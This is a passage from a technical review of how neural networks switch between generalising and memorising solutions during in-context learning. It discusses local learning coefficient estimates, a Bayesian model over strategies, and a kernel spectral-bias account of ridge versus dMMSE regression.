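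The formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for datasets of different sizes, the switch came between 600 and 700. The match is close, but it depends on a constant term from the prior, without which the formula gives about 445.

They then trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the polygon solutions, and each drop came with a rise in the estimated LLC, as the theory predicts. Yet no run went from pentagon to hexagon, although the formula gives the hexagon more than a thousand times the probability of the pentagon at 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the switch might be rare in training, for example because a high barrier of loss separates the two regions. Gradient descent has to find a path from one region to the other, whereas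 a Bayesian posterior can shift its probability across such a barrier.

They therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, in which every switch in training should correspond to a switch in the posterior, but a switch in the posterior need not occur in training. Most of the switches they saw fit this hypothesis, and two were inconclusive because the predicted crossover came at so few examples that the formula is unreliable. If the hypothesis is right, the theory can rule out some cases of fading but cannot be used to predict which of the others will happen, or when.

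### Passing through ridge

Carroll and colleagues applied the argument to in-context regression. Their main network had two layers, four attention heads per layer and 2.65 million parameters. They trained 24 copies from the same starting weights, varying the task diversity $M$, the number of tasks in the training pool, from 1 to 32,768 and giving one copy an unlimited supply. Each pool contained all the smaller ones, so all 24 networks trained on the first task and could be compared on it. Training lasted 150,000 steps with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay.

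Carroll and colleagues wanted to follow the networks without deciding in advance what to look for, so they recorded each network's predictions on 512 sequences from the shared task at 2,203 points in training. Each record is a list of 8,192 numbers. They pooled the records from all the networks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the records vary most. The first component roughly tracked progress in training. The second lined up with the difference between ridge and dMMSE, even though they added these two ideal predictors to the plot only after the analysis.

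| Task diversity, $M$ | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Straight to dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | To dMMSE, with a slight detour towards ridge |
| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge first, then to dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | To ridge, with no later departure |

The two components capture only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce turning points even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the detour because it coincides with a fall and then a rise in the loss on new tasks, measured separately in the same networks.

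In their explanation, the outcome depends on the number of tasks. With very few tasks, dMMSE should have a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge, so the formula never favours ridge. With an intermediate number, dMMSE has a lower loss but a higher LLC, so the formula favours ridge first and dMMSE later. With many tasks, dMMSE is only slightly more accurate but much more complex, so the switch comes very late.

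The networks with 16 to 128 tasks fit the second part. Their loss on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, 3,300 with 46, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. The delay grows with task diversity, as expected, but Carroll and colleagues do not predict any of these times. Predicting them would require a rule for converting training steps into examples. The obvious rule is to count the sequences seen so far, but all these steps fall in the first third of training, when the learning rate was still rising steadily from zero. The delay with 128 tasks is about six times the delay with 16 when measured in steps, but about 33 times when each step is weighted by its learning rate.

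### Measuring the complexity of the two solutions

Carroll and colleagues could calculate the losses of ridge and dMMSE directly. The LLC is harder to obtain because it belongs to a network's weights, and an ideal predictor has none. They measured it in the fully trained networks, using the method of Lau and colleagues:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

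The expectation is an average over weights near the trained weights $w^*$. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) samples these weights by taking gradient steps with added random noise, while a weak pull towards $w^*$ keeps the samples nearby. In a wide valley, the noise barely raises the loss, so the estimate is low.

They ran eight chains of 4,000 steps for each network and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain. They set $n\beta$, which controls how strongly the loss confines the sampler, to 30. In theory it should be $n/\log n$, which is already above 30 for 200 examples, but they raised it only as far as the estimates stayed stable.

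The estimates mostly support the explanation. Among networks that ended near dMMSE, the LLC rose with the number of tasks. It passed the LLC of the ridge networks at about the number of tasks where networks start to approach ridge before moving to dMMSE. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly, and larger networks still left ridge at slightly higher numbers of tasks.

Above 32 tasks, however, the LLC of the dMMSE networks stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that these networks may only approximate dMMSE. The plateau weakens the third part of the explanation, which holds that memorising a large pool is much more complex. They also could not measure dMMSE at high diversity, because no network ended training there. The evidence that complexity keeps networks from memorising large pools therefore relies on extrapolating a trend that had already flattened.

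The sampling was also least reliable at checkpoints the comparison depended on. In 22 of the 25 checkpoints the researchers examined, the loss drifted by less than 2% over the sampled steps. Judged by eye, the exceptions were the final checkpoints of networks with few tasks, whose chains had not settled. Most chains failed a stricter statistical test, but the researchers set that test aside because the differences it flagged were tiny in practice.

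They also estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller pools in the intermediate range, it jumped at about the time the network performed best on new tasks, as expected if the network was replacing a simpler solution with a more complex one. For larger pools the jump was weak or absent. By then the LLC was falling in all networks except those with the smallest pools, and this decline may have hidden the jump.

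### Must the simple solution always give way?

For any finite pool of tasks, memorising has a slightly lower loss, and $n$ eventually outgrows $\log n$. The formula therefore implies that memorising must replace ridge at every task diversity, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks kept the ridge solution.

A finite run can't settle the matter, because it may end before the switch. With an invented but not extreme loss gap of 0.0001 and LLC gap of 500, the switch comes near 92 million examples. With half that loss gap, it comes near 191 million, more than the 154 million sequences in each of Carroll and colleagues' runs. Still, Carroll and colleagues doubt that short training is the whole reason, because near the threshold the networks did best on new tasks well before the end of the run, at step 28,300 of 150,000 with 362 tasks.

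Another possibility is a storage limit like the one discussed earlier for Markov chains, where Gibson and colleagues found that the wait seems to become infinite at a finite diversity. This need not contradict the formula, which compares only solutions that the network can implement. If no setting of the weights memorises the pool well enough to beat ridge, the formula predicts no switch. Carroll and colleagues do not rule out a storage limit, but it seems less likely in their network than in the small Markov chain network, because theirs has 2.65 million parameters and only a few hundred tasks of eight numbers each to store.

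They also consider that the network may lose flexibility. The time of best performance on new tasks gets later as $M$ grows, and near the threshold it overlaps with the general fall in the LLC. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network on an unlimited supply of tasks and found that many of its internal weights collapsed towards zero during such a fall. A network might reach this point before it begins to memorise and then be hard to change. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion. The remaining possible explanation is that training does not follow the Bayesian rule.

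### Switches towards lower complexity

Grokking is a problem for the trade-off because the later solution is usually the simpler one. The memorising and general solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so if the general one has the lower LLC, the formula favours it from the start and cannot explain why the network memorises first.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the smaller terms in the free energy could explain why one solution replaces another. Suppose the two solutions have equal loss, but the general one has an LLC lower by 5 and a constant term higher by 40. The memorising solution is then more probable until $5\log n = 40$, or about 3,000 examples. With the standard normal prior that Chen and colleagues used, the constant includes half the squared norm of the weights, so the general solution would need larger weights. But in Kataria's grokking experiments the norm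 fell between memorising and generalising, which would lower the general solution's constant instead of raising it.

Grokking poses a further difficulty because the network trains on a fixed dataset, so $n$ does not change at all, whereas in regression every step at least brings new sequences. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore do not treat training time as sample size in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They use the LLC only to rank solutions that fit the data about equally well, and leave the timing of the switch to the optimizer's dynamics.

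They worked out the LLC by hand for two-layer networks that learn addition modulo a prime $p$ and square the signal in each hidden neuron. Each neuron has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing, so one direction per neuron is free. With $K$ neurons, and provided the network is not too wide, the LLC of a typical solution is

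$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p - 1)}{2}.$$

This local learning coefficient (LLC) is barely below half the parameter count. If a solution gives the same answers with only a quarter as many distinct neurons, the same formula gives a quarter of the LLC, under some technical conditions. In the experiments, the estimated LLC over training tracked the onset of generalisation.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes a mechanism that can move weights towards lower complexity without new data. It studies gradient descent with random noise after the loss on a fixed dataset has reached zero. The earlier example loss, $w_1^2w_2^4$, is zero along two lines, $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$, which cross at the origin. The LLC is 1/2 on the first line and 1/4 on the second. If the weights start on the first line, the noise makes them wander along it while the loss stays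 at zero. An average pull of strength $2/w_2$ draws them towards the crossing and grows without limit as they get closer. Once they reach the second line, they stay on it.

Lyu and colleagues proved a similar late bias for weight decay, but this one comes from noise. It could explain a switch between two solutions of equal loss, including a switch that harms generalisation if the simpler solution is the wrong one. Larsson identifies the likely limiting motion on each piece of the zero-loss set, but does not prove that the weights converge to it or join the pieces rigorously. He also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks.

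In Larsson's theory the LLC falls while the loss stays the same, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' explanation the LLC rises because the loss falls. The two are compatible, but the LLC of a network subject to both could rise or fall, and the LLC alone would not show the cause. In a single run, Hoogland and colleagues saw the LLC rise as their regression network first learned to use its input, then fall in two later stages as the network specialised in tasks of ordinary size and got worse at rare, extreme ones.

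### Does training behave like sampling?

Most results in singular learning theory describe how a Bayesian posterior changes as data accumulate. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable weights, and Hoogland and colleagues therefore call the Bayesian process an analogy. They used plateaus in the estimated LLC to divide training into stages, most of which coincided with recognisable changes, such as the formation of induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that learn from rewards, where sudden improvements coincide with sudden rises in the LLC.

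These are correlations, and one would expect them whenever a network builds new structure to lower its loss. They support the LLC as a measuring tool more than they support the crossover equation.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to connect the two processes directly. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC describes how much space there is to move at low loss. They derive that, within one region, the weights settle into a modified Bayesian posterior that gives more probability to places gradient descent can easily reach. This fits the missing switch from pentagon to hexagon. But the derivation assumes that the LLC is nearly constant across the region, which tends to be true away from transitions. It therefore describes how a network behaves while it keeps a solution, but does little to predict when the network will leave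 that solution.

Recent work has mostly narrowed the claim in the same way. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point in training as its own small Bayesian model, so the mathematics can be used at every checkpoint without assuming that the whole network evolves like a Bayesian posterior.

### How far to trust an LLC estimate

Even this narrower use depends on sampling well around a given set of weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the standard guarantees for SGLD do not cover these networks, because the guarantees require a limit on how fast the gradient grows. In a linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights, so with more than one layer the gradient grows too fast.

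Mathematicians can also calculate the LLCs of linear networks of this kind exactly, which makes the networks useful for testing samplers. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. A version of SGLD that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients was the most accurate. The samplers recovered real information about the local geometry, although nobody has explained why they work without the guarantees.

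Exact learning coefficients are known for few other networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds. A transformer's estimate therefore can't be checked against an exact value. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures local volume in a different way, which needs many fewer samples and works far from a minimum, where most checkpoints in a training run lie.

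The estimates also depend on how a network was trained. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different settings and found that a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum gave a lower LLC, even when the training loss had dropped almost to zero under every setting. The LLC of the ridge solution in Carroll and colleagues' networks therefore depends partly on Adam and its settings. A different optimizer could shift the LLC gap, and with it the predicted crossover, without changing either predictor. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* applies the same trade-off between loss and complexity to whole strategies, so it does not need to sample the weights.

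## Can Bayesian inference over strategies predict a network's behaviour during training?

LLC estimation samples a network's weights, but researchers can also model training without them. If they already know the few strategies a network might use, they can treat training as a gradual change of belief about which one is best, and check whether the network's predictions change in the same way. Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. It builds on an earlier finding that, on Markov chains, a weighted mixture of known strategies reproduces a transformer's output almost exactly.

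### Writing a network's output as a mixture

Park and colleagues wrote down four ways to predict the next state of a chain.

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the sequence alone | Frequency counting | Transition counting |
| Works out which stored chain produced the sequence | Frequency recall | Transition recall |

They used two tests to tell which strategy a network relied on. The first shuffles the states in the input, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order, so only a strategy that uses transitions should give very different predictions. The second infers a transition matrix from the network's predictions on a sequence from a new chain. If the network relies on stored chains, this matrix should be closer to the training chains than to an equal number of new random chains.

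Together the tests divided the map of training time and task diversity into four regions, each dominated by one strategy. Park and colleagues call these regions algorithmic phases. Comparing the network's outputs directly with those of the four strategies gave the same result.

Near the borders, no single strategy fits well. For each saved checkpoint, Park and colleagues therefore fitted a weighted average of the four strategies to the network's output, using nonnegative weights that add up to one. The fits were nearly perfect. With 64 chains, most of the weight went first to frequency counting and then to transition counting. After about 1,000 steps it began to shift slowly to transition recall. With 128 chains and learned positional embeddings, the network used frequency recall long before either transition strategy. The error on training chains fell smoothly in that run and showed little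 sign of these changes.

They also fitted the weights on sequences from the training chains only, then used the fitted weights to predict the network's error on new chains. The prediction followed both the fall in that error and its later rise. This is the best evidence for the mixture, because the fit did not use the new chains.

The phases also shifted with the network's width. In a network four times wider, transition counting appeared only with about 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before. Park and colleagues conclude that a wider network memorises faster. In the 2023 experiments on handwritten characters, by contrast, extra width made in-context learning last longer. When Park and colleagues cut the number of states from 10 to two, which makes each chain much easier to memorise, transition counting almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains.

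But a separate fit at every checkpoint only shows how the weights changed. It doesn't explain why they changed or provide a forecast for unfitted checkpoints.

### From weights to beliefs

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the separate fits with one formula. They borrowed rational analysis from cognitive science, which explains behaviour as the best response to an environment, given the learner's goals and limits. Their three tasks all use a pool of $D$ tasks:

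- **Balls and urns.** Each urn holds balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network sees balls from one urn and predicts the next. This is the Markov chain task without the transitions.
- **Linear regression.** This is the task of Raventós and colleagues, with ridge and dMMSE as the candidate solutions.
- **Classification.** The input lists noisy versions of items with their labels, and the network must label a query that matches one of them, much as in Nguyen and Reddy's task.

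In each setting, the memorising predictor assumes that the input comes from one of the $D$ tasks in the pool. The generalising predictor assumes only that it comes from the wider distribution from which the experimenters drew the pool. Suppose the pool has two urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 10% red, and the first ball drawn is red. The memorising predictor gives the mostly red urn a probability of 0.9 and predicts that the next ball is red with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour and predicts red with probability 2/3.

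Both predictors are already Bayesian, since each weighs possible tasks by how well they fit the input. Wurgaft and colleagues add a second level, a belief about which predictor to use. Their model's output is the average of the two predictions, weighted by that belief. Training changes only the belief, through the log odds

$$\eta = \log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right),$$

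where $N$ is the number of training steps. $\Delta L$ is the amount by which the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks exceeds the memorising predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the memorising and the generalising predictor.

The first term is the evidence for memorising. For an ideal Bayesian learner, it would grow in proportion to $N$. In a neural network, each further step adds less evidence, because the loss typically falls as a power of the training time. The exponent $\alpha$ accounts for this. At $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as many steps give twice the evidence.

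The derivation of this term is loose. It converts training steps into an effective number of examples by dividing the network's total reduction in loss by a predictor's own average loss. Doing this separately for each predictor would cancel $\Delta L$, so the formula needs the same conversion for both. Treating $\gamma$ as a fitted constant is safer than treating it as a derived one.

The second term is the prior preference for simplicity. Ideally, $K$ would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor, but no algorithm can compute that in general. Wurgaft and colleagues instead approximate it by stripping comments and spare white space from the predictor's Python code, adding any stored numbers it needs, compressing everything with four standard programs and keeping the smallest result. The generalising predictor needs little beyond its code,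 but the memorising predictor also needs the whole table of tasks, so $K_M$ grows with the size of the pool. Unlike the complexity penalty in the free energy formula, this term stays the same throughout training.

The loss gap and the two complexities come from the predictors. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the transformer's outputs.

### One crossing, step by step

Take a pool of 64 urns, with invented but convenient numbers. The code of each predictor compresses to 4,000 bits and each stored urn takes another 250, so $K_G = 4{,}000$ and $K_M = 20{,}000$. With $\beta = 0.3$, the complexity charge is

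$$\ln 2 \times (19.5 - 12.0) \approx 5.2,$$

which means that before any training the odds are about 180 to 1 in favour of generalising. Let $\Delta L = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. The evidence is then $0.02\sqrt{N}$. For some input, suppose the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 60% and the memorising predictor 80%.

| Training steps, $N$ | Evidence for memorising | Log odds, $\eta$ | Belief in memorising | Predicted probability of red |
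|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | −4.5 | 1% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | −3.2 | 4% | 61% |
| 30,000 | 3.5 | −1.7 | 15% | 63% |
| 67,000 | 5.2 | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 76% | 75% |
| 200,000 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 98% | 80% |

The memorising predictor has the lower loss from the start, but the network should keep generalising until the evidence for memorising outweighs the prior's penalty on it. In the model, this is why the generalising solution appears at all.

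### How closely the model matches

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers, with 64-dimensional hidden states and one attention head per layer, for 100,000 steps on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks. Each combination of context length, task dimension and MLP width produced a map of 11 training runs, in which each cell is one pool size at one checkpoint. They fitted the three parameters separately for each map, using 80% of its cells and holding out the other 20%.

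They also measured a relative distance, which is 0 when the transformer's outputs match the generalising predictor and 1 when they match the memorising one. The fit did not use this distance, so comparing it with the probability the Bayesian model assigns to memorising is a separate check. The table gives the averages over 72 maps.

| Task | Match between predicted and actual outputs | Correlation of belief with relative distance |
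|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

The right-hand column is more convincing. The memorising and generalising predictors give almost the same answers on sequences from a large pool, so nearly any weighting of the two would match the transformer there. The relative distance depends on which predictor the transformer is closer to, even when the two predictors differ only slightly.

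The held-out cells come from the same kind of runs as the fitted ones, so they mostly test whether the formula can interpolate between fitted cells. Wurgaft and colleagues also evaluated the match only on training tasks, and they list new tasks as a next step. Park and colleagues' simpler mixture had already matched network behaviour on new tasks, though with far more fitted weights.

Dropping any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the preference for simplicity becomes far too strong. In the worked example, the complexity penalty would be about 11,000 instead of 5.2, and the switch to memorising would come after about 300 billion steps. Without $\alpha$, the switch comes much too early, after about 260 steps in the example. The ablations show that the formula must weaken both terms somehow, but not that power laws are the right way to do it.

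### Predicting when generalisation fades

Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch,

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

A larger pool raises the complexity penalty in the numerator and shrinks the loss gap in the denominator, and the exponent magnifies both effects. In the worked example, going from 64 urns to 128 raises the penalty to 7.8. This would move the switch from 67,000 steps to about 150,000 if the loss gap stayed at 0.02, and to about 270,000 if the gap narrowed to 0.015. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the time to fading grows more than proportionally with task diversity.

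They tested this on the balls-and-urns task, defining the switch as the step at which the relative distance passes 0.5. Pools of up to 128 urns needed no more than the usual 100,000 training steps, but they extended training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. As predicted, the time to the switch grew faster than the number of urns. The curve fitted well except at the two largest pools, where the transformers memorised more slowly than predicted. The data therefore support the direction of the prediction but not its exact form at the largest pools, where accuracy matters most for extrapolation.

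The regression results are less tidy. Raventós and colleagues' network began to move away from ridge later when it was trained on more tasks, but the starting time grew less than proportionally to the number of tasks. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a network can start to leave a solution long before it is halfway to the next one. But a formula meant for all three tasks should account for both the starting time and the halfway time, and nobody seems to have tested it on the starting time.

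Wurgaft and colleagues also predicted that the relative distance would follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and that behaviour would change fastest near the switch. Both predictions held, but they amount to one, because an S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle.

### A theory with nothing to fit

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study the balls and urns task with topics as urns and words as balls. They call the model of Wurgaft and colleagues phenomenological, meaning that it describes the competition without deriving it from the data. They set out to calculate when each predictor becomes available.

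With $D$ topics over a vocabulary of $K$ words, the network has $D(K-1)$ numbers to learn before it can recall the topics. For an ideal learner with $N$ documents of $T$ words each, the average loss above that of perfect recall is about

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}.$$

Recall therefore needs more training words than there are parameters in the topics. The counting rule is a much simpler function, and the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on $D$. With a large pool, there is thus a range of training set sizes in which only counting can be learned, and this range widens in proportion to $D$. Trained transformers matched both scaling predictions. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the loss against $NT/(DK)$, the curves for different vocabularies and numbers of topics coincided, with no fitted parameters.

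In Cagnetta and Christensen's experiments, $N$ is the size of a fixed collection of documents. They searched for good training settings and took the best checkpoint, so their curves show what a network can learn from the data when optimisation is not the bottleneck. In the runs of Wurgaft and colleagues, $N$ counts training steps, each with new sequences. Because $N$ measures different things, linear growth in one case is compatible with faster growth in the other.

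Combining the two creates a difficulty for the Bayesian interpretation, though. The largest pool in the timing experiment, 512 urns with eight types of ball, has 3,584 parameters. Each training batch has 64 sequences of 128 balls, or 8,192 balls. By the formula above, an ideal learner would be within about 0.002 of the best possible loss after 100 batches, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues trained on this pool for 10 million steps to see the switch. The transformer had enough evidence but was slow to use it, and their formula accounts for this slowness entirely through $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

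Cagnetta and Christensen leave the dynamics of training as an open question and the link to Wurgaft and colleagues' model to future work. They also object to the word "memorising" because the later solution stores the topics rather than individual documents, so it still generalises to new documents on the same topics.

### What the fitted parameters can absorb

Wurgaft and colleagues use only three parameters to fit a map with hundreds of cells. This is their main reply to the comparison with Park and colleagues, whose method would need more than 900 weights for many of the same maps and could not predict a cell outside the fit. The small number of parameters fairly answers the charge of simple overfitting, but it is harder to say what the parameters mean, because each map gets its own three.

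Wider MLP layers, for instance, lead to more memorising. The model matches this with a $\beta$ that falls exponentially with width, which Wurgaft and colleagues take as a sign that larger networks penalise complexity less. This is plausible, but the value of $\beta$ is fitted rather than predicted from the width.

The complexity measure also needed a manual adjustment. In three of the classification settings, the transformers memorised small pools although memorising had almost no advantage in loss. The Bayesian model could explain this only if storing a few items were much simpler than copying a label from the input, but the compressed code for the two predictors was about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues report multiplying the generalising predictor's code size by five in those settings. Even then, the model gave memorising too little weight for some small pools. Compressed code size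 does not reflect which operations are easy for a transformer, which they call a crucial limitation.

At a constant learning rate, some networks also stopped partway between the two predictors, whereas the formula predicts a complete shift to memorising. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes brought the networks closer to the predicted curve. In regression, it did so with 500 warm-up steps (during which the learning rate rises from zero) but not with 5,000.

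Some interventions change the outcome without changing the quantities in the formula. Gibson and colleagues used a reduced gradient to raise the diversity threshold for Markov chains. This left both predictors' losses and compressed sizes unchanged, so the formula could match the shift only with refitted parameters. Turnbull and Simon, whose kernel account is not fitted to training curves, delayed memorisation in transformers by changing the statistical shape of a pool of 256 tasks but not its size.

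### What a match in behaviour leaves open

The method works only if researchers can list the strategies beforehand. They can do this for urns and regression, but in the handwritten-character experiments they expected in-weights learning (IWL) to be the later strategy and did not identify context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) until 2025. A mixture of in-context learning (ICL) and IWL would still have assigned weights to both, even though it left out CIWL.

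Wurgaft and colleagues answer that, in their tasks, other strategies soon predict the transformer's outputs much worse than the main two. They leave out the earliest part of training, when a regression network may simply predict the average, and chose the cut-off by hand. They think adding Park and colleagues' four strategies should be straightforward, but they have not done it.

A good match also doesn't show how the weights change. Gibson and colleagues found that Park's four phases correspond to four different circuits, which supports the list of strategies. But either an induction head or a wide enough task recognition head can produce transition counting, and a model of behaviour can't show which one the network uses.

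It also can't explain why identical settings sometimes lead to different outcomes. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Most either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps. A formula that contains only training time and pool size gives all 64 networks the same belief. If that belief were split evenly between the two strategies, each network would average them, which is a poor description of a group in which some networks generalise and others don't.

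Wurgaft and colleagues say they deliberately did not model how gradient descent carries out the trade-off. Their one-layer networks lost the generalising solution on balls and urns without ever having an induction head, so an explanation based on induction heads would not cover that case.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) comes closer to extracting a network's beliefs without a fitted formula. It extends each regression prompt with the transformer's own predictions, 100 times per prompt, to infer which tasks the network treats as likely. With more tasks in the pool, these implied beliefs moved from the memorising predictor's towards the generalising predictor's. With 32 tasks, they approached the generalising predictor's first and the memorising predictor's later in training. However, the method measures beliefs about which task produced the input, not about which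 strategy to use.

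## Is the fading solution an unfinished version of the later one?

Turnbull and Simon argue that in regression a network learns only dMMSE throughout training, whereas the explanations so far treat ridge and dMMSE as rival solutions. On their account, a network that has learned only the simplest parts of dMMSE computes roughly ridge, and it gets worse at new tasks as it learns the rest. This would resolve the paradox they describe, that training on a fixed pool of tasks can produce a network that handles new ones. They derive the argument for kernel models, which have fixed features, and then test it on transformers.

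### Learning a target in pieces

Kernel regression uses a kernel $K(z, z')$, a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, and training adjusts only the weights in this sum. A very wide neural network with a suitable initialization behaves much the same way, because its features barely change during training.

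Every kernel has a set of basic functions, its eigenfunctions, each with a positive number called an eigenvalue. Any target the kernel can learn is a sum of eigenfunctions, and the model learns the parts with the largest eigenvalues first, a tendency known as spectral bias. After $n$ training examples it has learned a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \zeta}$$

of the part with eigenvalue $\lambda$, where $\zeta$ shrinks as $n$ grows. When $\zeta$ is 0.001, the model has learned 99% of a part with eigenvalue 0.1 but only 1% of a part with eigenvalue 0.00001.

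Training time has a similar effect to the amount of data. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the training of very wide networks splits into separate directions, each learned at a speed set by its eigenvalue.

In the regression task, the input $z$ is the whole sequence written as one list of numbers, which has 152 entries for 16 examples in eight dimensions. Turnbull and Simon use kernels that treat all the entries alike, so the kernels don't distinguish inputs from targets. The eigenfunctions are then approximately polynomials in the entries, and those of lower degree have larger eigenvalues. They have not proved this in general, but it matched the numerically computed eigenfunctions of four common kernels.

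### The best straight line through dMMSE

The pool with slopes $+1$ and $-1$ shows why the simple parts of dMMSE resemble ridge. With noise variance 0.25 and one example at $x = 1$, dMMSE estimates the slope as $\tanh(4y)$, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply from $-1$ to $+1$.

Suppose a learner can so far use only straight lines in $y$. The line that best predicts the slopes in the pool is $y/1.25$, which is exactly the ridge estimate. The best line depends only on the pool's mean and variance, and these are 0 and 1, the same as for the Gaussian distribution that ridge assumes. If the learner can also use a $y^3$ term, the best curve is about $1.23y - 0.20y^3$, and the coefficient of $y^3$ depends on the pool's fourth moment. (A $y^2$ term would not help, because the pool is symmetric.)

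| What the learner can use | Estimate at $y = 0.6$ | Expected squared error, pool tasks | Expected squared error, new task with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool's mean only | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| A line in $y$ (ridge) | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| A cubic in $y$ | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Any function of $y$ (dMMSE) | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

The error on pool tasks falls at every stage, while the error on the new task falls and then rises. This happens as the model fits the same target more and more closely, without a second solution.

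Turnbull and Simon's word for the early stages, "truncation", therefore means the best fit available at low degree, not the first terms of a Taylor series. The first Taylor term of $\tanh(4y)$ is $4y$, which gives an estimate of 2.4 at $y = 0.6$, five times the ridge estimate.

### The full regression task

With $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the first part of dMMSE that a kernel learns has degree one. It applies the average training task $\hat\mu$ to the final input $x_{L+1}$. Parts of even degree contribute nothing, by symmetry. After the degree-three part, the prediction is approximately

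$$\hat\mu^\top x_{L+1} + \frac{d}{L+d+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i - \frac{L}{d}\hat\mu\right)^{\!\top} x_{L+1},$$

where each coordinate of the inputs has variance $1/d$. The average of $y_i x_i$ points along the true task, so the sum over examples is an estimate of it. Ridge uses the same sum, but also multiplies it by a matrix inverse that corrects for chance overlaps between the inputs. With many more examples than dimensions, the overlaps average out and the inverse is close to a single number, so ridge and the degree-three formula nearly agree.

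The higher parts depend on finer statistics of the pool, which Turnbull and Simon describe with cumulants. The first two cumulants of a distribution are its mean and covariance, the third measures skewness, and the fourth measures kurtosis, or how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second are all zero. Skewness first enters fully at degree five and kurtosis at degree seven. A finite pool has some skewness and kurtosis by chance, even when its tasks come from a Gaussian, and these deviations identify the particular tasks in the pool.

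Turnbull and Simon prove an exact version of this link. Replacing the pool in the dMMSE formula with a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance gives ridge regression that uses the pool's mean and covariance in place of the true ones. Ridge therefore equals dMMSE without the higher cumulants, but only approximates dMMSE cut off at degree three.

### Three phases

In the first phase the model predicts from the average task, in the second it estimates the task from the examples, and in the third it shifts that estimate towards the nearest training task. Ordinary networks also start with something like the first phase. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found that networks learn from the statistics of the answers alone before they use the inputs.

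Even a model stopped at the best moment falls short of ridge. On average, the degree-three formula recovers only a fraction

$$\frac{L}{L+d+1}$$

of the true task when the pool's mean is zero, because it lacks ridge's correction for overlapping inputs. For 16 examples in eight dimensions the fraction is 64%, and reaching 99% would take 891 examples. Part of the remainder appears at degree five, in a term that ridge and dMMSE share. In this case it would raise the fraction to about 85%. A kernel can use it to improve on new tasks only if the pool has little skewness, because otherwise a memorising term of the same degree comes with it. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that transformers often learn the useful term earlier than a kernel would.

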